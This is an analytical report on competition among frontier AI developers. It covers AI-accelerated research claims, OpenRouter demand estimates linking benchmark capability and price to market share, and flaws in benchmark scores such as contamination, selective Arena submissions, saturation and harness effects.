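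Developers rarely publish their loss figures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded in December with a curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Pachocki proposed that developers use the figures to set common limits on how fast they advance. Loss has two weaknesses as a way to rank developers. It depends on the text and on how each model divides it into tokens, so two companies' figures are comparable only if they measured the same text in the same units. It also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a developer with a lower loss than a rival could still have a worse coding agent.

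### A contest to automate AI research

Some people think being ahead has little to do with customers. If AI systems can do AI research, the developer whose systems do it best can improve its next model faster, use that model to improve the following one, and pull away from its rivals. A developer's position then depends on the best model it has for its own use and how much that model speeds up its work. Mink adds in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a developer gets its own models early, which gives its staff time to build workflows around them, and can afford to run them on a large scale.

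If two developers are level on Epoch's index and one starts to improve 1.7 times as fast as the usual 14 points a year while the other continues at the old rate, the first would be almost ten points ahead after a year. That is about twice the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. But if both speed up equally, neither gains a lead, so a developer's position depends on how much more it speeds up than its rivals.

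OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own use of agents. In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), it estimated how often agents finished research tasks assigned by staff without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at OpenAI's list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would, hypothetically, give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

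OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks had changed as well as the models, which could greatly affect the success rate. If agents always finish 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, their success rate is 24% when 10% of the tasks staff give them are easy. If staff learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 65%, the success rate rises to 46% with no improvement in the agents. The real change in the mix was probably less extreme, but the figures can't be used to separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation.

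The Rundown AI also reported that staff whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas OpenAI had sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. More computing power may also explain part of the rise in research activity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* made this point about an earlier report from September, in which OpenAI's experiments per researcher had reached a record while its available computing power had grown substantially.

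These internal figures largely measure adoption by OpenAI's own researchers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks the growth in that use by valuing it at list prices, which the researchers do not pay. Heavy use by experts who could do the work themselves is some evidence that the agents help. It is weaker evidence than a purchase, because unproductive use does not come out of anyone's budget.

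The AI Futures Project based its November forecast mainly on evidence from Anthropic, and published it eight days before OpenAI's figures came out. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. Using the company's own version of the Epoch index, it estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI assistance was making progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the multiplier is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

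Lifland and colleagues were surprised because even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in a dramatic public split in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group wants companies to pause or slow down, so an alarming forecast supports its case, although it also published its reasoning and asked readers for corrections.

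The estimate behind the forecast is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave METR speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did use free tokens.

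Most of the evidence is also secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what they found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That fits the idea that internal methods are a competitive asset, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how large the asset is. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how investors saw its progress, because it was preparing to sell shares at the time (Altoona Mirror, *Research group*, 2026).

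Even taken at face value, the published figures do not rank the two companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to delegate, so a company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

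In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared two ways to predict when AI will be able to replace a leading company's software engineers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One used the company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers. They extended the trend in uplift minus one, which is the gain in speed. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI today and the gain doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in eighteen months.

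But uplift is hard to measure, whereas auditors can check revenue. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This conclusion assumes the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

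### When chips limit sales

Supporters of capability also argue that a good model may sell poorly because its developer doesn't have enough chips to meet demand. Suppose customers want 150 units of work from developer A and 100 from developer B, but A has chips for only 100. If the 50 units that A turns away go to B, B will have 60% of the market and A 40%. Without the shortage, A would have had 60%.

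Some shortage of this kind probably exists, since Vercel's gateway reroutes some requests because of limits on customers' traffic. But those figures do not show how many sales any one developer loses.

A shortage of computing capacity is also part of a developer's competitive position. Customers cannot use a model that its developer lacks the capacity to run, and a benchmark score at maximum effort does not measure how many customers the developer could serve at that setting. If developer A's shortage lasts a year, developer B may keep the customers it gained.

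Developers also choose how to divide their chips between customers and their own research. If 1,000 researchers each used agents at a rate of $2,400 a day at list prices, their usage would total $48 million in 20 working days. A developer with spare chips would lose few sales by allowing this, but one that has sold all its capacity would give up as much as $48 million in sales in the hope of a better model later. Outsiders would need to know how each company allocates its computing power to tell which situation it is in, and Anthropic has proposed that developers publish this.

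Prices are a rough clue to whether a developer has enough chips to meet demand, because one that doesn't would normally raise them. In November the two leaders lowered theirs: Anthropic made Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, and OpenAI cut its price to the same level with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies may have had enough chips that month, or the new models may need less computing power per token.

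## Do higher scores win customers?

To test whether higher scores bring in business, researchers need sales figures for many models, along with their scores and prices. OpenRouter is one of the few public sources of such data. It is a marketplace where software developers reach nearly every company's models through a single interface, mostly to run coding tools and other agents. It publishes how many tokens each model processes, and its customers can switch models by changing one string of text in their code.

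Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, largely from Internet Archive copies of web pages. They matched each model version to its benchmark results and list price from Artificial Analysis. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, so it can answer a question as well a year after release as on its first day. If buyers leave it, they are probably reacting to something other than the model itself. Because OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion, Zhang and colleagues studied each version's share of sales instead of its total.

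They could not use Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index directly because the company had rescaled it several times, so they estimated each model version's capability from individual benchmark results. Their statistical model was closely related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They measured capability in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the models on sale vary. The best available model gained about one standard deviation a year, so a lead of 0.2 equals about ten weeks of progress.

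### From single choices to market shares

Economists use discrete-choice models of demand to study how people choose among cars or breakfast cereals, and the same method works for AI models. Each option has an appeal, a number that goes up with quality and down with price. Because buyers don't all choose the same option, economists also give each buyer a random personal liking for each one, which stands for everything the researcher cannot see. Each buyer then picks the option with the highest total of appeal and personal liking.

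If the random part follows a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the market shares follow a simple formula:

share of option i = e^(appeal of i) / (sum of e^(appeal) over all options)

Suppose version A has an appeal of 1, while version B and "anything else" each have an appeal of 0. Since e^1 is 2.72 and e^0 is 1, A's share is 2.72 / 4.72, or 58%, and the other two get 21% each. A is the better product, but B keeps a fifth of the market because some buyers have their own reasons to prefer B.

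Researchers can also run the formula backwards. "Anything else" is the outside option, and dividing A's share by the outside option's share gives 2.72, whose natural logarithm is 1, which is A's appeal. So the shares are enough to work out how attractive each version was to buyers. What remains is to find out how much of that appeal goes with capability and how much with price. Zhang and colleagues estimated this equation:

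ln(share of version / share of outside option) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + controls

The outside option consists of free versions, models without benchmark scores and a long tail of small models. The controls are the version's speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model, and whether its weights are open. The equation also has a constant for each developer and each week. The capability coefficient, θ, measures how strongly a version's share rises with its measured capability at a given price. The price coefficient, λ, measures how strongly its share changes with price at a given capability.

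### What a better score is worth

Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation to 11,004 weekly records of 261 versions, from February 2024 to May 2026. They left out later weeks because OpenRouter's data no longer measured the outside option in the same way. They estimated θ at 2.74 (standard error 0.37) and λ at 0.69.

If two versions differ only in that one scores 0.2 standard deviations higher, the higher-scoring version should sell about 1.7 times as many tokens, because its appeal is higher by 2.74 × 0.2 = 0.548, and e^0.548 is about 1.7. The same improvement would raise a version's market share from 2% to 3.4%, or from 30% to 43%. The second increase is less than 1.7 times because a version that already has 30% of the market has fewer other buyers left to win.

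The better version could also charge about 2.2 times its rival's price and sell as many tokens, earning about 2.2 times the revenue. A price higher by a factor of e^(0.548 / 0.69) would exactly cancel its extra appeal of 0.548.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the estimate with the Epoch index for the 93 versions that both measures cover. The coefficient was 2.05 per standard deviation, and the highest score on the index rose by 1.16 standard deviations a year. Epoch AI puts that rise at 14 points a year, so one standard deviation is about 12 points. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by five points, or about 0.41 standard deviations. A version with that lead should outsell an otherwise identical rival by about 2.3 to 1.

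But buyers do not switch immediately. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version's share closes about 12% of the remaining gap to its new level each week, so it takes five and a half weeks to get halfway. OpenAI caught up with Fable 5.2 in about a week. In that time, a lead of this size would have put the leading version only about 11% ahead in sales. A five-point lead therefore has a large commercial effect if it lasts for months, but very little if it lasts for days.

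### Why the price coefficient is not the effect of price

Zhang and colleagues warn against reading λ as a prediction that a developer who raises its price by 10% will lose about 6% of its tokens. Developers choose their prices, and they may charge more for a model that is better in ways the benchmarks miss, such as reliability. Expensive models then sell better than you would expect from their price and score alone, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

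Economists usually deal with this by looking for an event that changed prices but had no other connection to demand. Zhang and colleagues tried the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which cost about a tenth as much as established models. Competitors barely changed their list prices in response. When the researchers applied the same procedure to all 26 eight-week windows in the data, most gave a coefficient between 0.49 and 0.85, with the DeepSeek window in the middle. So the procedure was picking up the ordinary pattern that more expensive versions sell less, not the effect of a price shock.

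The figure is also doubtful because it implies that developers would do better to keep raising prices. If a 10% price rise lost a developer only 6% of its tokens, its revenue would go up by 3% and its costs would fall. Some developers may hold prices down to gain market share, but it would be odd if all of them did. Zhang and colleagues also looked at versions whose developers changed the list price, which gave a λ of 0.87 (with a range from 0.36 to 1.49). Estimates worked back from sellers' apparent profit margins were between 1.4 and 1.9. If λ is 1.87 and θ stays the same, a lead of 0.2 standard deviations would justify a price only about a third higher, instead of 2.2 times as high.

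One way around the problem is to compare sellers of the same model, since their product is equally good. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) does this for open-weight models, which many companies host and sell on OpenRouter. (Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models.) When a host charged 10% more for a model, it processed about 10% fewer tokens. Some of that drop came from OpenRouter's software, which can choose the host itself and takes price into account. Changing hosts is also much easier than changing models, so this figure does not show how buyers would react if Anthropic or OpenAI raised a price.

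### Scores or brand?

The capability coefficient has a similar weakness. A developer with high scores may also have a trusted name, good documentation and a well-liked coding tool, and any of these could be why customers choose its model. Zhang and colleagues made several checks.

The constant for each developer already removes anything that applies equally to all of its versions over the whole period. As a stricter test, they gave each developer a separate constant for every quarter, so that a company's improving reputation would not distort the result. The coefficient rose slightly, to 2.88. The effect also remained substantial when they measured capability differently, with a coefficient of 2.48 using only knowledge tests and 2.00 using only agent tests. Both measures used fewer tests, and noisier measures tend to give lower coefficients.

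These checks do not rule out every other explanation. A developer may focus most of its marketing on its most capable version, and makers of coding tools may set that version as the default. A company-wide constant does not control for these differences between versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that qualities such as reliability or skill with software tools could inflate the coefficient if they are correlated with high scores.

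Because there is a constant for every developer in every quarter, θ comes from comparing each company's own versions, such as a large Claude model and a small one. Anything that makes buyers prefer Anthropic to OpenAI as a company goes into the constants. A developer can use θ to guess how much more it would sell if its next model were better, but it doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's sales lead over OpenAI comes from better models.

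The coefficient may also be falling. Zhang and colleagues got 3.19 for the period before May 2025 and 2.56 after it, while the price coefficient hardly changed. A lead of 0.2 standard deviations would have multiplied share by 1.9 in the first period and 1.7 in the second. They treat the drop as a real change in the market, and think the likely reason is that traffic now goes to a few leading models that score about the same. The spread of capability among the five biggest sellers did narrow, from 0.40 to 0.28 standard deviations. Their explanation is plausible, but the two coefficients have standard errors of 0.68 and 0.30, so the difference of 0.63 is smaller than the uncertainty about it and could be chance.

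### Programming is different from trivia

An average over all buyers hides large differences between uses. OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into twelve uses, and Zhang and colleagues estimated a capability coefficient for each. The table shows seven of the twelve. The third column shows how much a lead of 0.2 standard deviations would change a small version's share, and the last shows how long a leading version took to lose half its share within that use.

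| Use | Capability coefficient (Zhang and colleagues) | Effect of a 0.2 lead on share | Time to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.03 | × 1.8 | 9 weeks |
| Role-play | 2.23 | × 1.6 | 29 weeks |
| Technology | 2.06 | × 1.5 | 14 weeks |
| Translation | 1.83 | × 1.4 | no measured decline |
| Science | 1.73 | × 1.4 | 15 weeks |
| Health | 1.59 | × 1.4 | 38 weeks |
| Trivia | 0.54 | × 1.1 | 37 weeks |

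Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.45, so the ones in the middle of the table may not differ, but those for programming and trivia do. When a coding agent makes a mistake in step 3, it may waste the next 20 steps, so a more capable model can save a lot of money. Almost any model gives the same answer when asked for the capital of Mongolia, and the coefficient for trivia is so small that it might be zero.

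The coefficients in the table rest on fairly old data, from April 2024 to May 2025. Zhang and colleagues prefer this period because OpenRouter then listed every model in each use, whereas it later listed only the 50 largest. When all weeks are included, the coefficient falls to 1.9 for programming and to about zero for trivia. The gap between the two remains, but 3.0 is probably too high an estimate of the effect today.

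Translation is unusual in having a middling coefficient but no decline on average. A version's share of translation work grows for much of its first year, which offsets the later decline. Versions more than a year old process 12% of translation tokens, compared with 0.2% of programming tokens. A company whose translations are good enough has little reason to test the latest release.

### How quickly a version loses its buyers

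If buyers favor more capable models, each new model should take customers from the old ones. Zhang and colleagues tracked 62 versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability when they came out. They measured from four weeks after each version's first sales, to exclude the initial rush. The typical version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of that point and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% of that share left.

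Zhang and colleagues found that newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the share that older versions lost. They tracked versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed. These versions were not improving, so if they lost share as a group, the alternatives must have become more attractive. The researchers then divided the loss according to who gained share in the same week.

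The "four fifths" estimate is uncertain. It is based on only the 28 versions still on sale after a year, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 112%. (The figure can exceed 100% because other factors sometimes help a version.) With a different definition of a leading version, the estimate falls to about two thirds. Price cuts on older versions explain almost none of the decline.

Zhang and colleagues tracked 277 applications and found that model versions lost usage because each app moved its traffic to newer models, not because the apps themselves were shrinking. A new leading version typically entered an app's ten most-used models one week after launch.

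The share that a version loses over a year provides a check on the capability coefficient, θ. If a version stays the same while its rivals improve by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, a θ of 2.74 implies that it should lose about 94% of its share in a year. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss without using θ and found that it was about 92%. They made the same comparison for each of the twelve uses, and the predictions were right on average, including for versions released after the period used to estimate the coefficients.

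If capability draws buyers away, a stronger rival should take more share. But Zhang and colleagues found that an older version lost no more share in the eight weeks after a very capable rival launched than after a less capable one. A sceptic could say that buyers simply move to whatever is new. Zhang and colleagues reply that comparable rivals appear more than once every two weeks, so the effects of several launches overlap in each eight-week window and cannot be separated. This is a fair defence, but it means that the evidence that capability is the cause comes from comparing versions and uses, not from the effects of individual releases.

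A falling share need not mean falling revenue. Total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the developers' own sales. If spending had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the drop would have been between 67% and 78%.

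Developers also stay ahead longer than their individual models do, because they keep releasing new ones. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of the money spent on OpenRouter. Within four weeks of the release of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lost three quarters of that share, mostly to other Anthropic models. Anthropic was the top developer by revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, although its share swung between a third and two thirds. When a developer's own release put it ahead of the average of the five leading developers, its lead in capability shrank from about 0.5 standard deviations to 0.3 in six months and 0.2 in a year. That estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a developer's lead fades over a year or more, while its models are replaced within months.

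### Cheaper models that buyers pass over

Open-weight models had less than half of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, although Demirer and colleagues found that they cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat that figure in the version published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026. The introduction to the 2025 paper says that open models consistently had less than 30% of tokens, but the paper's weekly data show their share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, including Grok Code Fast 1.

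Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models had 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, even though they cost about six times as much as open models. Open models scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and in the first half of 2025 they took an average of 13 weeks to match a new leading closed model. Nagle also works at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

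Some buyers paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching all such buyers would have saved about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, roughly 70% of total spending. They extrapolated from a marketplace with less than 1% of total use, using Menlo Ventures' estimate of the market's size. The estimate compares models only on price and benchmark scores, so part of the $24.8 billion may be what buyers paid for something else. Nagle and Yue see the sum as a measure of how much buyers care about other things, such as the cost of switching, trust in a brand, or reluctance to use a foreign model, but say they cannot tell these apart.

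Zhang and colleagues' coefficients give a rough estimate of how much of closed models' 80% share of tokens scores can explain. At six times the price, closed models should sell only 0.29 times as many tokens as equally capable open ones. The best model's lead over the best open model shrank from 0.76 standard deviations in early 2024 to 0.39 in spring 2026. That lead should multiply closed models' sales by 8.0 at the start of the period and by 2.9 at the end. Together, price and capability predict that closed models would get 70% of tokens with the early 2024 lead and 46% with the spring 2026 lead.

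Closed models' actual share was 80%. The prediction treats all closed models as one product and all open models as another, which is crude. It also uses the price coefficient of 0.69, and if buyers care more about price than that, the predicted share is even lower. Better scores therefore account for a good part of closed models' success, but not all of it. The rest could come from quality that benchmarks don't measure, or from commercial reach: habit, contracts, reputation and a place in the tools that people already use.

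There is some evidence for each. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of OpenRouter, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. Claude cost $3 per million tokens read and Gemini cost $1.25. Claude also did worse on a coding benchmark, 60.4% against 72.9%, yet programmers used it more. By the price coefficient of Zhang and colleagues, Claude's higher price alone should have held it to about 55% of Gemini's tokens. Fradkin suggests that Claude may be better at coding in ways that the test missed, or that it may simply work better with particular coding tools. (The comparison is not quite fair, because the version of Gemini that many people could get at the time was free but limited how much they could use it.)

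Grok Code Fast 1 was fast and cheap but not the most capable model on sale when xAI released it in August 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that it still won a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week. They credit xAI's partnerships with coding apps and its subsidised prices, including a free offer in the popular app Roo Code. Use of Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, kept growing steadily, so Grok seems to have brought in new use more than it took customers from other models.

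Demirer and colleagues saw something similar in several launches, and this looks at first like a contradiction of Zhang and colleagues, who found that rivals take most of what an older version loses. The two groups measured different things. Demirer and colleagues counted tokens for 20 days on either side of a launch, and a version can hold on to all its tokens while its share of a growing market falls. Their account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to reconcile with the basic formula. It replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and barely affected other developers' models, whereas the formula assumes that a newcomer draws from everyone in proportion to their share. When Zhang and colleagues changed the formula so that a developer's own versions could be closer substitutes, the part of the loss that went to the developer's newer versions rose from about a tenth to about a third. Rivals'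 part was still 79%. (The two add up to more than 100% because the older version gained a little on other grounds.)

Buyers do not always choose the most capable model. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in all twelve uses in 2025, although Google's models led in just over half of them by December. Models used for programming had an average score of 0.51 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 0.32 for translation. The cutoff for the top tenth of tokens, ranked by model score, was about 0.6, when the best model on the market scored more than 0.7. But buyers did move to better models as they came out. The model score for the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year, while the average price buyers paid stayed roughly flat.

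### One model or several

A better score has more effect when buyers use several models and can shift work between them than when they use only one and rarely look at others. Fradkin found plenty of multihoming, the use of models from several developers at the same time, among popular apps on OpenRouter. Users of the coding apps Cline and Roo Code relied mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. But an app has many users, each of whom may be loyal to one model.

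Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to study individual firms. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most firms that used at least two models still relied on one for more than 90% of their use, though a substantial minority used a second model for 15% or more. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were trying out other models, not assigning different jobs to different models.

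This is weaker evidence of loyalty to a developer than it appears, because almost all the popular models on Azure in that period were OpenAI's, so a firm that used two was often choosing between two OpenAI products. Azure's records would not show whether it also bought Claude from another provider. The 2026 journal version uses only OpenRouter data, and its four headline findings do not include this one.

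Firms that concentrate their work like this can still be among the many Ramp customers that pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. A business might pay OpenAI for 95% of its work and Anthropic for a small trial, and Ramp would count it as a customer of each. If many businesses do this, a new model with a higher score can quickly win many trials without winning much of the work. Token shares on OpenRouter are therefore a better test of whether scores win business than customer counts are.

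### Buyers who can leave easily

All of these results come with one large reservation, which is that OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch. They are mostly developers of apps who came to the marketplace because they wanted a choice of models. Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing, and so are people who use ChatGPT or another developer's own app. Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market. (They also report that Menlo Ventures is one of OpenRouter's investors, so Menlo has a stake in the marketplace as well as in Anthropic.)

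Zhang and colleagues describe these customers as the most sensitive to price and capability. The rest of the market probably responds less, and more slowly, to a better score. A bank that has spent months checking one model against its own rules has to repeat much of that work before it can use another, and a gain of 0.2 standard deviations may not be worth the trouble. When a developer changes the default model in its consumer chatbot, millions of people move to the new version at once, without having compared its scores with those of rival models.

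For an AI developer whose revenue comes mainly from coding tools on pay-as-you-go terms, the capability coefficient (θ = 2.74) is a reasonable guide to how much revenue a better model would bring in. Much of the business that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for is on longer contracts. For those customers, 2.74 is probably closer to an upper limit, and a lead has to last longer than the few weeks an app developer needs to switch.

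## Do benchmark scores capture the quality buyers pay for?

Scores and prices leave part of what buyers choose on OpenRouter unexplained, and some of that may be quality that the tests miss.

When benchmark scores are used to compare developers, it matters whether an error favours one of them. An error that adds ten points to only one developer's models can put the wrong company first, while one that adds five points to every model leaves the order unchanged.

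### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the best-known source of error in benchmark scores. If a test question was in a model's training data, the model can answer it correctly and then fail on a customer's slightly different one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked for contamination in MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They searched the web for nine questions from each subject, 513 in all. They counted 13.8% of them as contaminated, meaning that the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

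A question can be online without having been in any model's training data, so six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, were also tested on 100 questions before and after rewording. GPT-4o rewrote the questions so that they required the same knowledge but described key people or things instead of naming them. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the reworded ones.

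Qwen3 dropped from 83% to 69%, while GPT-4o stayed at 59%, so Qwen3's lead shrank from about 24 points to 9. Anyone choosing between the two on the original questions would have correctly picked Qwen3 but badly overestimated its lead.

The size of the effect is open to doubt. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have given it an advantage. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%, so something probably went wrong in how the researchers ran that model. They also estimated that contamination adds about four points to a score, but they calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring it.

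The study's last experiment is stronger evidence that the models had seen the test questions. The researchers hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing text. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14% of the time. Some wrong options are guessable, but a model that had never seen the questions should rarely match the wording exactly. All six models are more than a year old, so the study can't show which of today's leaders benefits most from having seen test questions.

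Testers can protect themselves by keeping questions secret. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% of its Intelligence Index. Testers can also use material too new for the models to know well. Epoch AI did this with SpireClimb, which tests whether models can win the card-based strategy game *Slay the Spire*. The game is nearly ten years old and much has been written about it, so Epoch's researchers also tried the sequel, which came out this year. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games on the sequel's hardest setting, against 17% on the original's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Astra was clearly using more than what it had learned about the first game.

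### Choosing which results to publish

Contamination can happen by accident, but a developer can also deliberately improve its position by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on Arena, where it ranked second. When Arena's operators added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised. They also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and tightened their rules.

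Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of about two million Arena comparisons. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

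Testing many variants helps a developer get a higher rating even if none is better than the rest. If a developer enters 27 equally good variants and luck in the voting typically moves each one's rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points above that variant's true level on average. In March 2026, only 22 points separated Anthropic in first place from OpenAI in fourth.

Counting only votes cast after the model's release removes that kind of luck from the published rating, but the developer keeps a second advantage. If the variants really differ, the developer learns which style Arena's voters like and releases that one. Voters may genuinely prefer it, but a style that wins votes in a short chat is not necessarily what an insurer wants for its claims department.

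Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and argued that a developer who chooses to submit more variants than a rival has not received better treatment. That answers the charge of unfairness, but a small company that can't afford to train 27 variants is still at a disadvantage. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists contamination, wrong answer keys and selective reporting on Arena among the reasons benchmarks are unreliable measures of what models can do.

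### When every leading model passes

SpireClimb also shows that models with similar scores on a saturated benchmark, one on which the best models all score near the maximum, can perform very differently on harder tasks. In six months the leading models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of their games at the basic difficulty, where GPT-6 Astra won 98%. On the hardest setting, where the best human players win an estimated 85% of their games, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models that Epoch tested won almost none. A buyer who saw only the basic-difficulty results would miss this difference between the leaders.

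Errors in the answer key make saturation worse. If 4% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 96%, and a model that scores 98% has probably learned some of the mistakes.

Testers respond to saturated tests by writing harder ones, but these do not last long. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, with the harder version 4.0 in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues had called version 4.0 saturated. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, head of benchmarking Greg Burnham and research engineer Tom Adamczewski argue that saturation is less alarming than it looks and discuss how AI can speed up the writing of new tests.

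### Who runs the test, and with what tools

The choice of harness, the software that runs a model through a test, can affect a benchmark score as much as the choice of model. OpenAI used its own harness when it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, about 70 points more than Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* quotes ARC Prize, which runs the test, as finding that Astra scored 63% and reached 99% only with a new adapter, the software that connects the model to the test.

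On those figures, the adapter accounted for about 37 of the 70 points between Astra and Claude Opus 5. Astra still leads by 33 points without it, so OpenAI's model was much better at this test, but the published gap was about twice the gap under ARC Prize's own set-up.

MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, argues that the adapter is not unfair in itself. If ChatGPT or Codex normally keeps a model's reasoning from one step to the next, then testing the model that way is closer to what customers get. MindStudio objects to OpenAI's chart comparing Astra's result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The chart doesn't show whether Claude Opus 5 would have gained as much from a similar adapter, which a buyer would want to know.

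Safety systems also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers, programs that block requests they identify as dangerous, and these sometimes stop a model in the middle of harmless work. Zapier, which sells workflow software, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 31.4% on its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which tests models on business workflows. But Fable's classifier blocked some of the steps, and an older model, Claude Opus 5, completed them. Opus 5 took part in 260 of the 657 tasks, or about 40%, and the cost Zapier lists for Fable excludes the cost of Opus 5. The score is a fair measure of what a customer with the same fallback would get, but a poor measure of Fable 5.1 alone.

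Changes in the scoring rule can have an even larger effect. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes its own version of Zapier's test, which scores the share of each task's objectives that a model completes without breaking a rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on that version. Fable's 31.4% comes from a different scoring rule, so the two numbers don't show that Astra is more than twice as good.

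### One number, several rankings

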